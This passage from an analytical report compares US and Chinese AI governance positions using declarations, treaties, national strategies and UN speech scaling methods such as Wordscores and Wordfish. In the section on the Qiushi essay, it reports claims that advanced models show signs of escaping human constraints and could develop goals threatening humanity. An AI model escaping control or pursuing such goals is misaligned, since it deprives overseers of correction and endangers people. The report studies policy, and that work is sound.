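The difference may lie in scope. The nuclear clause in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) also covers actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, whereas the Lima statement concerned only the decision. All nuclear-armed states opposed or abstained on the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to RSIS, and China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained, which is consistent with this reading. (The abstention also puts the similarity score between the United States and China for the 2025–26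 session at −0.5.) China's refusal in 2024 is therefore evidence about its view of the nuclear clause, and hardly any about its view of the rest of the text.

The American refusal in Paris looks more like a disagreement over policy in general. Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Paris statement contained no regulations, but it called for a "human rights based" and inclusive approach and tied AI to the UN's development goals.

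Britain refused to sign the same text for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson complained that it contained too little of practical use about global governance, according to HCAMag. The standard spatial model cannot explain a refusal on those grounds, because in that model a state that wants a stronger text should still prefer a weak one to nothing.

Before the A Coruña summit, the US government had already opposed UN talks on military AI. According to Just Security, its January 2026 military AI strategy accepted no constraints on the use of AI beyond a standard of "any lawful use", and called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The previous administration had launched a US-led declaration on responsible military AI at the 2023 summit, but its successor let it lapse. These positions suggest that Washington objected to the summit's purpose, whatever it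 thought of particular clauses.

China's position was less clear. According to a Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, its delegation at the summit called for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and for the UN to play its "due role". Neither request is an obvious reason to reject the text.

Geopolitechs also summarises the view of Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, that the United States declined because rules might erode its lead in military AI, while China declined because vague terms such as "responsible use" might entrench that lead. Jin was not speaking for the Chinese government and had good reason to present its refusal favourably. But if the account is even roughly right, the two powers' only shared refusal came from opposing interests and should not count as agreement.

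### Two treaties with different members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later, where 29 countries signed. Xinhua reported that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

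WAICO's Council of member states makes its decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training and research for developing countries, matching those that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN's role, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). None of these requires a member to regulate its AI developers. Joining WAICO is a bigger step than signing a declaration, but it gives little evidence of how strict a government wants the rules to be.

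Any state can join the organisation, so the United States has more choice about staying out of it than China has about staying out of the European convention. Its absence is still weak evidence about policy, because it would have reason to avoid an organisation led by China and based in Shanghai even if it liked the programme.

SESEC lists 37 members of WAICO as of August 2026. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the European Union. Only Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal are also among the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña text. If both lists were drawn at random from the UN's members, they would share about nine states. The division resembles the one among early sponsors of the American and Chinese UN resolutions, and it too may reflect general alignment more than views on AI. It is not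 a complete division, since Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention on its first day and later joined WAICO.

### Scaling treaty commitments

With enough treaties, researchers can estimate ideal points from commitments in much the same way as from votes. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu did this in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), by applying to ratifications the kind of spatial model that scholars had developed for votes in the US Congress. In a simple version,

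P(state i joins treaty t) = Φ(β_t × (x_i − m_t))

where x_i is the state's ideal point, β_t the treaty's discrimination parameter and m_t the midpoint between joining and staying out. With β_t at 1 and the midpoint at 0, a state at 1 joins with a probability of 84% and a state at −1 with a probability of 16%.

Lupu used the estimates to compare treaty members with non-members that had similar preferences. A simpler comparison could exaggerate what human rights treaties achieve, because governments that already respect human rights may be the most likely to join. Joining the UN convention on discrimination against women was still associated with better respect for women's rights, but the treaties on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

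The method assumes that staying out of a treaty reflects what a state wants. This is doubtful for the United States, where ratification normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States signed the UN convention on women's rights in 1980 but has never ratified it, while China ratified it the same year. Few people would infer from this that China's government cares more about women's rights. The positions are reversed on the main treaty on civil and political rights, which the United States ratified in 1992 and China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. The estimates become useful only when a state has made many such decisions, because the peculiarities of each one then matter less.

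AI has only two treaties of this kind so far. The United States has signed one and China the other, and the model could fit that pattern with almost any distance between them. China could not have signed the convention, which is the one the United States signed, so the two countries made comparable choices on only one treaty.

### The government or the forum

The change of president explains much of the American record. The Biden administration signed the European convention and all four declarations issued during its term. The second Trump administration has signed one of three declarations and has not joined WAICO.

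On 5 February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse the military AI text in A Coruña, but on 21 February both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. Neither government had changed in between, so the difference must come from the subject, the wording or the host. The New Delhi declaration set no specific requirements. The United States also voted that month against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, so its endorsement in New Delhi did not mean it had come to support global governance.

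China's choices varied although Xi led the country throughout. It signed the general texts of Bletchley, The Hague, Paris and New Delhi, but not the more specific Seoul ministers' statement or the last two military texts, which were also more specific. The hosts' alliances with the United States do not fully explain this, because China also signed texts hosted by Britain, the Netherlands and France, which are allies too. Seven declarations are too few to be sure, but on this record China's decision to sign depends more on how much a text would commit it to, while the American decision also depends on who is president.

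## Content analysis of national AI strategies

Governments write far more about AI than they sign or vote on. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had a national AI strategy, according to Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and how it plans to get it. Content analysis turns these documents into numbers by sorting their statements into categories under fixed rules.

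Content analysis gives researchers evidence on subjects such as technical standards and open models (AI models that anyone can download and modify), on which the General Assembly has held no recorded vote. But the numbers mostly measure how much a government writes about a subject, so two governments that want opposite rules can have the same numbers.

### From documents to a distance

The researcher first chooses which documents to analyze, and this choice can decide much of the result. Faveri and Bhasin accepted any document that was only about AI and covered a whole country, so they left out general digital strategies and plans for a single ministry.

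Researchers next define categories, either borrowing them from an existing scheme or drawing them from the texts. Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies, noted recurring ideas and wrote a codebook, a list of categories for coders to apply. One broad category, support for national AI research, includes a narrower one for training more skilled workers. They then reread every strategy and copied out the wording that supported each code, so readers can check why they counted Spain's training grants as support for research.

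Categories are of little use unless different people apply them in the same way. The usual check is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as the chance-corrected similarity scores for votes:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is now the disagreement between coders, and D_e is again the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders read ten passages and decide whether each one favours binding rules. Both answer yes for two passages and no for six, and they disagree about the other two, so D_o is 0.2. Together they make 20 judgements, 6 yes and 14 no. D_e is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from those 20 differ, which is 2 × 6/20 × 14/19 = 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.442 = 0.55.

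That alpha is low, even though the coders agreed on 80% of the passages. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. If the coders had agreed on eight noes out of ten passages and never on a yes, their agreement would still be 80%, but alpha would be −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

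Published comparisons of AI strategies often report no statistic for agreement between coders. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, had an editor check samples of the coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not calculate one. Faveri and Bhasin report none either. Discussion can improve the final codes, but without an agreement statistic readers cannot tell how often the coders initially disagreed.

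The last step turns the codes into a distance. If p_k is the share of one state's passages in category k and q_k is the other state's share, a simple measure is

distance = ½ × (sum of |p_k − q_k|)

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two documents have no category in common. Here are two invented strategies:

| Category | State A | State B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
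| Economic growth | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Safety | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| National security | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| International cooperation | 15% | 30% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the distance is 0.25. A quarter of State A's passages would have to change category for its strategy to match State B's.

### Human coders, word lists and language models

Hand coding is slow, but a person can usually tell whether a passage supports or attacks a rule. The simplest alternative is a dictionary, a list of words for each category that a computer counts. It is perfectly reliable, since the computer gets the same count every time, but its validity can be poor. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". A dictionary would record that as a loss of interest in safety, even though the administration's July 2025 AI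 plan provides for national security evaluations of new AI capabilities.

Topic models don't require the researcher to define categories in advance. The algorithm groups words that tend to occur in the same passages, and the researcher names the groups afterwards. A group containing "chips", "export" and "control" shows that a government writes about export controls, but not whether it wants more of them. English and Chinese texts share hardly any words, so a topic model tends to separate them by language unless someone translates them first.

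Large language models can apply a codebook in either language and judge the position a text takes as well as its subject. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models. Conclusions based on the models' coding were wrong for about one in three hypotheses with the best models of the time, and for about half with small models. Models have improved since then, so the error rate is probably lower today.

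Even a highly accurate model can show a false gap between two states if it makes more mistakes in one language than in the other. Suppose 10% of the passages in both an American and a Chinese strategy favour binding rules, and the model finds 90% of these in each language. It also wrongly counts 2% of the remaining passages in English and 8% in Chinese. Its accuracy is 97% in English and 92% in Chinese, but it would classify 10.8% of the American passages and 16.2% of the Chinese ones as favouring binding rules, although the true shares are equal. A researcher can correct for this by having people code a random sample in each language, but this requires some of the work the model was meant to save.

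### What the comparisons have found

An early comparison of the United States and China, *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), relied mostly on counting words. Hine and Floridi weighted a word more heavily the more frequent it was in one document and the rarer it was in the others, then listed the 20 words with the highest weights in each document. Seven words made the list in at least 75% of the national Chinese documents, but no word did so in the American ones. Hine and Floridi took this to mean that the Chinese documents were more consistent in focus.

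However, the sample had 16 American documents and, judging by the averages in the article, only four national Chinese ones. A word therefore had to appear on three Chinese lists but twelve American ones, and the American documents came from three administrations. Some of the difference in consistency may reflect the unequal number of documents.

Hine and Floridi also found that American documents mention China much more than Chinese documents mention America. The full report of the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, mentions China 205 times. Only one national Chinese document mentions America. It does so eight times, usually together with the European Union or Japan or in connection with an American standards institute.

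Counting named countries is a doubtful measure of rivalry, though, because Chinese official writing often doesn't name its target. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, accuses "individual countries" of imposing round after round of export controls on AI and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. Nearly all readers would take this to mean mainly the United States, but a search for "America" would miss it.

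Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground instead. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, most of them from 2023 or later, and read them in the original languages. They adapted their coding scheme from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents at Georgetown University. They marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method each dealt with, then graded how far the two countries' understanding overlapped.

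| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested parties |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

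The two countries thus overlapped more on the risks than on how to address them. The weak group also includes limits on computing power, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues depends on.

The two samples came from different kinds of author. In the Chinese sample, 34% of passages came from the state or the Party, 48% from companies, and the rest from other authors. In the American sample, 86% came from the executive branch or Congress. Siddiqui and colleagues included companies because they influence policy and show how firms apply the rules in practice. But the comparison is therefore largely between the Biden administration and Chinese companies and scholars, which limits its use as a measure of the distance between governments.

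Siddiqui and colleagues summarise a comparison of AI rules by Giardini and Fritz (2024), which found a similar mixture of agreement and difference. American and Chinese rules were close on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity requirements but differed in method. The United States tended to prohibit particular practices, while China required licences for certain systems.

Faveri and Bhasin's study is the newest and broadest, covering 74 national strategies published between 2017 and 2025. They mark each code as present or absent in a strategy. Support for AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies and ethical use in 68, but human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. Fewer than 30 propose legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments share general language but make different commitments.

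Faveri and Bhasin's study has no separate result for the United States and China, but it shows which categories could distinguish two governments. If two of the 74 strategies are picked at random, the chance that only one supports AI research is about 8%, compared with about 43% for having human rights as a goal. A distance based mainly on the most common categories would therefore make almost any two countries look close. It would also miss countries that publish in languages other than English. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies that were not in English, although their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in another language.

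### Emphasis and position

Several of the overlaps that Siddiqui and colleagues graded as moderate are between quite different rules. For example, both the United States and China required developers of some AI systems to report to the government. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied this requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. China applied it to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A small model behind a popular news app might therefore have to be reported only in China, and a huge model that the public couldn't use might have to be reported only in the United States.

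American and Chinese documents also treated dangerous capabilities and outside audits differently. Biden's order treated the risk of chemical weapons in terms of how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, grouped with gambling and pornography. The American texts treated outside audits as desirable, while a Chinese company's white paper presented them as an option for firms that could not do the evaluation themselves.

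A coder can record direction as well as subject. If F passages favour a rule and A passages oppose it,

position = (F − A) / (F + A)

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose two states each devote 20 of their 100 passages to export controls on chips, with the rest divided identically among other subjects. In State A's strategy 18 passages favour the controls and 2 oppose them, and in State B's it is the reverse. The distance between their category shares is 0, but their positions are 0.8 and −0.8.

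Coding the direction of a government's position still does not identify its ideal point. If one government wants to require a licence for models above 10^23 operations and another only for those above 10^26, both would score 1 on licensing, even though the first would regulate models a thousand times smaller. A coder cannot tell the two apart if their strategies give no threshold.

### Coding the plans of July 2025

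The American and Chinese governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025, which makes the plans convenient to compare. They are the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two later texts add detail on the Chinese side: the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 and an official plan for international cooperation on AI, which the Shanghai government summarised in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

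| Subject | Question for the coder | American plan | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Should the state check AI for serious risks? | Yes: national security evaluations led by a federal centre | Yes: technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
| Open models | Should the state encourage them? | Yes: they could become global standards | Yes: open source is among the measures for cooperation |
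| Standards | Should states work them out together? | No: American standards should spread around the world | Yes: states should coordinate their technical standards |
| The UN's role | Should the UN lead on AI governance? | No: the priority is to counter Chinese influence in such bodies | Yes: the UN is the most authoritative and representative framework |

A coder who recorded only which subjects each side mentions would find all four on both sides and measure no distance between them. Coding each position as 1 for yes and −1 for no gives a gap of 0 on safety and open models and 2 on standards and the UN, for an average of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

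That average depends on the score for the American position on the UN, which is inferred from a heading in the plan, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan also tells federal agencies to work in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies for rules that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to AEI, an American think tank. A second coder might therefore score the American position as 0, which would lower the average to 0.75.

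Changing a question can matter even more. The White House wants "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted by FedScoop, a government technology news site. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) suggests that the aim is presumably for other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. Qing Yuan objects to states that export a single standard of values. If the question were whether the world's open models should carry American values, the two governments would take opposite sides, and the average gap would rise from 1 to 1.5.

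Which answer matters depends on what the agency has to decide. An agency with the power to ban the release of open models would probably find that both governments oppose a ban, but the two would disagree if an agency had to choose which country's models to recommend.

### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

The 2025 Chinese plan refers in general terms to "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Qing Yuan essay is much more specific, stating that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", possibly threatening human survival. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

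Judged only by what it emphasizes, the essay would move China closer to the American researchers who warn of human extinction, but its proposals are less dramatic. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for industry to experiment and respect for each state's right to choose how it regulates. The essay proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for slowing AI development, and its rejection of a "single regulatory template" would be hard to reconcile with uniform limits enforced by inspectors.

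It is also unclear whose position the essay represents. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Other Chinese sources from the same autumn are mixed. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government warned in a safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". But in September China had dismissed what it saw as American "fearmongering", and was more immediately worried that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

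A government can worry about both political content and models escaping their developers' control, and still dislike the way American companies talk about extinction. Its rules would depend on which worry it put first, since controls on political content do little to stop a model from escaping.

Two versions of the *Qiushi* essay show how editing can affect measured emphasis. Eleven days after the essay appeared online, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version that kept the description of the problems and dropped the proposals. The warning about loss of control takes up part of one paragraph in each version, but the original has 17 paragraphs and the short version has six. The warning's share of paragraphs therefore rises from 6% to 17% without any change of view.

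### Translation, audience and age

Translation can make a tentative statement read as a definite one. In the official English version of China's 2025 plan, AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". In an unofficial translation of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI "can also be" an international public product. A coder who reads only the official version might record a commitment to share AI, although the Chinese wording is more tentative. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" in the *Qiushi* essay is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the original term to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The ordinary Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a translator has to choose between two categories that most English codebooks keep separate.

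The two plans of July 2025 also differ in genre. The American plan mainly gives instructions to the federal government, as the archive page AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. The Chinese government released its plan at an international conference in Shanghai, where it was seeking partners. One would therefore expect more about solidarity in the Chinese plan even if the two governments wanted the same rules. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out international declarations and focusing on what each side tells its domestic audience.

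Genre also affects what a strategy omits. Faveri and Bhasin point out that national security may be rare in AI strategies because governments deal with it in separate defence documents. Its absence from a strategy is therefore not evidence that a government doesn't care about it.

Hine and Floridi compared local Chinese AI plans with a national plan from 2017 and found more than 400 passages that closely matched it. Shenzhen and the district of Nansha had copied a section on healthcare research outright. Hine and Floridi suggest that such plans may partly be "a box-ticking exercise" to show loyalty to the Party. Treating each plan as separate evidence of Chinese priorities would count the same evidence several times.

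In the United States, the difficulty is more often deciding who speaks for the country. During Trump's first term, documents from Congress used ethical terms significantly more than Trump's executive order on AI did. In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies published proposals for governing AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing of every model above a certain amount of computing power. Siddiqui and colleagues counted company documents as American policy. A researcher who did so now would place the United States much closer to strict regulation than the White House's plan alone would.

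Strategies also go out of date quickly. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and drew heavily on Biden's executive order for the American side. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five months before they presented the study at a conference. Chinese texts change too, if less abruptly. A draft safety standard from early 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted this. Estimates from strategies therefore need a date. If an American text from one administration is compared with a Chinese text from another year, the differences may be due as much to timing as to disagreement between the governments.

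### Why use strategies at all

Defenders of content analysis can reply that UN votes leave out most of what an AI agency would do. None of the recorded UN votes on AI dealt with whether developers should register large models, who should test them or whether companies may publish them for anyone to download. National strategies contain at least some evidence on all three. Governments also write strategies without waiting for another state to propose a text, so a researcher can compare two countries on a subject neither has raised at the UN.

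Emphasis is also the right thing to measure for some purposes. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find topics for talks between the United States and China. A topic is suitable if both governments take it seriously, and they may have more to discuss if they disagree about it. For example, the researchers recommend that officials discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities, because both countries value testing but test for different things.

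An agency with vetoes needs to know specifics, such as how large a training run each government would allow. The strategies that come closest to answering this contain numbers, such as the reporting thresholds in Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

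## Placing states by their speeches

Almost every UN member gives a speech in the General Debate, which opens the General Assembly's session each September. National AI strategies appear years apart and serve different purposes, whereas these speeches are all given on the same occasion, and each government chooses its own subjects. Text scaling places the speeches on a scale by counting words. Unlike the coding of strategies, it doesn't need categories, and nobody has to read the speeches first. But the scale may reflect how speechwriters write as much as what governments want.

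### The General Debate Corpus

In 2017 Baturo and colleagues published the UN General Debate Corpus, a collection of 7,314 speeches by 198 countries between 1970 and 2014. All the texts are in English, with the UN's official translation used where necessary. Of the speakers whose post was known, about 44% were heads of state or government and 49% were their deputies or foreign ministers. In *Words to unite nations* (2025), Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi extended the collection back to 1946 and forward to the present. It now has more than 10,000 speeches, which anyone can search by country, topic, word or year on the website *UN Speeches*.

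A spokesperson for Germany's UN mission told Baturo and colleagues that these speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Governments can also use them to raise matters that would be unlikely to come to a vote. In 2014, for example, Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States had not paid compensation due under a World Trade Organization ruling.

Speeches in the UN General Debate are still meant to persuade. George W. Bush used his in 2002 to set out the case for war with Iraq, and Tony Blair praised it in a memo as part of the right strategy "to get the job done". The speeches have also become much shorter, falling from an average of 8,230 words in 1970 to 1,451 in 2014, which leaves less text for estimating each government's position.

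### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced a method now known as Wordscores. The researcher picks a few reference texts and uses outside evidence to give each one a position on a scale. The computer then scores other texts by how closely their words resemble those of each reference text.

Suppose reference text A is at −1 and reference text B is at 1. In an example from Laver and colleagues, the word "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in A and 30 times in B. A reader who sees only this word should therefore think there is a 25% chance (10/40) that the text is A and a 75% chance that it is B. The word's score is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. A new text's score is the average score of all its words, counting every repetition.

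Most words carry little information about a speaker's position. If 80% of the words in a new speech score 0 and the other 20% score 0.5, the speech scores only 0.1. Scores for new texts therefore bunch together, and Laver and colleagues stretch them until they are as spread out as the scores of the reference texts. This preserves the order of the speeches and the relative size of the gaps between them. But the method then assumes the spread instead of measuring it, and the distance between two governments depends on which other speeches the researcher scored with theirs. Laver and colleagues recommend always reporting the unstretched scores too.

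Baturo and colleagues used the method to place countries on a scale from −1 (Russia) to 1 (the United States) based on their 2014 speeches. Like Focaldata's line from Washington to Beijing, this scale can't measure the gap between the two countries at its ends.

Measuring the gap between the United States and China on AI regulation would require reference speeches by other governments. According to Laver and colleagues, these should cover the whole range of positions and be the same kind of text as the speeches to be scored. An EU speech might serve at the strict end, since the EU has a binding AI law. A speech for the lenient end is harder to find, because the obvious candidate is the United States, one of the two states being measured.

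### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, removed the need for reference texts. They called their method Wordfish and tried it on German political parties. Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, sets out the model and its assumptions. The number of times word j appears in speech i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events. Its average, λ_ij, depends on four quantities:

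log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j × θ_i

- α_i allows for the length of speech i;
- ψ_j is how common word j is in general;
- β_j is how strongly the use of word j depends on the speaker's position;
- θ_i is the position of the speaker.

The last two correspond to the discrimination parameter and the ideal point in the model for votes. In an invented example with three speakers and four words, speaker C's speech is twice as long as the others but otherwise like them, so α is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for C and 0 for A and B.

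| Word | ψ | β | A (θ = −1) | B (θ = 0) | C (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| technology | 3.00 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| innovation | 1.79 | 0.69 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| sovereignty | 1.79 | −0.69 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| solidarity | 1.10 | −1.10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The last three columns give the average counts that the model predicts. B and C both use "sovereignty" six times, but C's speech is twice as long, so C uses it at half the rate.

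The computer has only the word counts and must estimate everything else. It starts with rough guesses, then holds its figures for the words fixed while it estimates the speakers' positions. It rescales the positions to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then holds them fixed while it re-estimates the figures for the words. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

We can place C in the example by comparing how often it uses two words, which cancels out the length of the speech. C uses "solidarity" 12 times as often as "innovation", and the logarithm of 12 is 2.48. At position 0 the logarithm of the ratio would be 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69, and each step of 1 along the scale adds 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. C's position is therefore (2.48 − 0.69)/1.79 = 1.

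Comparing "innovation" with "technology", which all three speakers use at the same rate, gives an estimate of β for "innovation". The ratio of "innovation" to "technology" is 3/20 for A and 24/40 for C, four times as high. A and C are 2 apart, so the ratio doubles with each step of 1, and β is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69.

Real counts vary by chance around the average. A word that averages 3 uses per speech will be missing from about 5% of speeches and appear six or more times in about 8%. Positions estimated from short texts are therefore imprecise.

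The rescaling also affects measured preference distance. If the gaps between all governments doubled from one year to the next, scaling each year separately would still set the variance to 1, leaving the measured gaps unchanged.

Baturo and colleagues used correspondence analysis, which also needs no reference texts, to test whether speeches help explain what governments do. In the 2000s the United States pressed other countries to sign agreements not to surrender American citizens to the International Criminal Court. One of the three dimensions taken from the speeches helped predict which countries signed. Governments that expressed stronger concern about security and terrorism were more likely to sign. Baturo and colleagues present this as an illustration that needs further analysis.

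### Emphasis, style and translation

Wordfish finds the difference in word use that best separates the speeches, and the researcher must then decide what that difference means. In the example, A uses "solidarity" more often and C uses "innovation" more often. That might reflect their views on regulating AI, but the same difference could appear if A came from a poor country seeking aid and C from a rich one seeking customers.

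The method also ignores word order. "We support global governance of AI under the United Nations" and "We reject global governance of AI under the United Nations" differ by one word in ten, so two governments with opposite policies could be placed close together. Scaling works best when governments on different sides talk about different things. Riesch adds that the model treats "debts" and "liabilities" as no more alike than "debts" and "pizza". It also assumes that a word means the same thing everywhere, although "chip" can mean a semiconductor or a snack.

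Differences in style can look like differences in policy. A president speaking to voters at home uses different words from a foreign minister reading a text cleared by several departments. If one country sends its president and another its foreign minister, some of the measured gap between them may come from the choice of speaker.

If every delegation uses a diplomatic formula such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase gets a β near zero and doesn't affect any state's estimated position. A phrase that only EU members use is more of a problem, because it moves their estimated positions closer together and away from everyone else's, even if those members disagree about AI. The sponsorship scale has a similar weakness, since group membership largely predicts a state's position on it.

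Translation directly affects the comparison between the United States and China. The American speech in the corpus is in its original English, while a speech given in Chinese appears in a UN translation. The main dimension could therefore partly separate translated speeches from original ones. The UN translates every speech into all six official languages, so a researcher could repeat the analysis on the French versions, where both countries' speeches are normally translations. If the gap between the two countries changed a lot, language would be part of the explanation.

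Another check would be to remove everything about AI from the speeches and scale the remaining text. If governments come out in the same order, the original scale was probably not measuring their views on AI.

### Speeches on arms control

Wordfish gives each speaker one position, although governments can be close on one subject and far apart on another. Riesch's extension, Wordkrill, estimates several dimensions at once but forces them to be uncorrelated. This distorts the results if, for instance, governments that want strict rules also tend to want a larger role for the UN.

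Finke and Risse, in *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, dealt with the problem by separating subjects first. They analysed all 13,773 speeches by member states in the Assembly's First Committee from 1993 to 2019. That committee now handles the resolutions on military AI, though the first came only in 2023.

Their analysis had three steps. First, a topic model sorted the vocabulary into eight topics, two of them procedural. The others were regional conflicts, landmines and similar weapons, the arms trade, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and a mixed topic that included outer space and cyberspace. Finke and Risse removed country names beforehand because countries mention themselves so often.

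They then combined each country's speeches for each year, which gave 3,117 texts, and ran Wordfish 1,000 times for each topic. Each run used a different random sample of words, and words closely tied to the topic were more likely to be included. For nuclear weapons, for example, many of the samples included "plutonium" and few included "landmine". A country's position on a topic is its average over the 1,000 runs.

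In the third step, Finke and Risse looked for topics on which countries' positions follow much the same pattern. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few underlying dimensions. Two of these accounted for about 78% of the variation in positions.

| Dimension | One end | Other end | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | Security: defence, aggression, strikes | Humanitarian: violence, displaced people, assistance | Security side | Security side |
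| Weapons of mass destruction and new technologies | Status quo: existing treaties, realism | Challengers: discrimination, double standards | Status quo side | Status quo side, somewhat less firmly |

The United States and China were thus on the same side of both dimensions on average, although they have long been at opposite ends of the general voting scale. This makes sense for nuclear weapons, where the existing treaties give both countries a privileged position. Finke and Risse say that China had moved into line with Russia and the United States by the mid-2000s. They plot the positions without giving a figure for the gap, but the result suggests that general voting records may not show how far apart states are on military AI.

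The American position also changed with the president. Under Barack Obama it moved towards the humanitarian side on conventional weapons. The move stopped as international tensions rose from 2014, and Donald Trump's first administration reversed it. Under George W. Bush, American speeches had changed little from those of the Clinton years, but the United States ended up further from the average because most other countries were moving towards humanitarian language.

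Finke and Risse compared the positions they estimated from states' speeches with a measure Risse had built from votes on arms control resolutions. On conventional weapons the two correlate at 0.54, so votes account for less than a third of the variation in the speech-based positions. On weapons of mass destruction the correlation is −0.17. Finke and Risse expected it to be weak because that dimension is about what kind of arms control states want rather than how much.

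Other evidence supports their reading of the scales. Countries that trade more arms speak more in terms of security, and countries with nuclear weapons are more inclined to defend the status quo. Countries that have, or allegedly have, chemical weapons are more likely to be challengers. Some of the words at the challenger end of the scale, such as "baseless" and "innocent", are ones governments use when answering accusations. A country may therefore look like a challenger partly because others have accused it.

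Speeches respond to events more than votes do. A war that causes great human suffering can push every country towards humanitarian language at once. If the United States and China shift by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, but a researcher who followed only one of them could mistake the shift for a change of policy.

Finke and Risse found that their scale for weapons in outer space measured how much countries talked about the subject, not what they wanted done about it. A scale for AI could easily have the same problem, since some governments still hardly mention AI.

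### Combining votes and speeches

There are few votes on AI to show which side a government took, and speeches, though plentiful, are harder to interpret. *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text* (Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic, 2018) combines the two in one model, where the same underlying preferences produce both a politician's votes and the words of their speeches. In the simplest version of this idea, the equations for votes and word counts share the same θ, and the computer looks for the value that fits both best.

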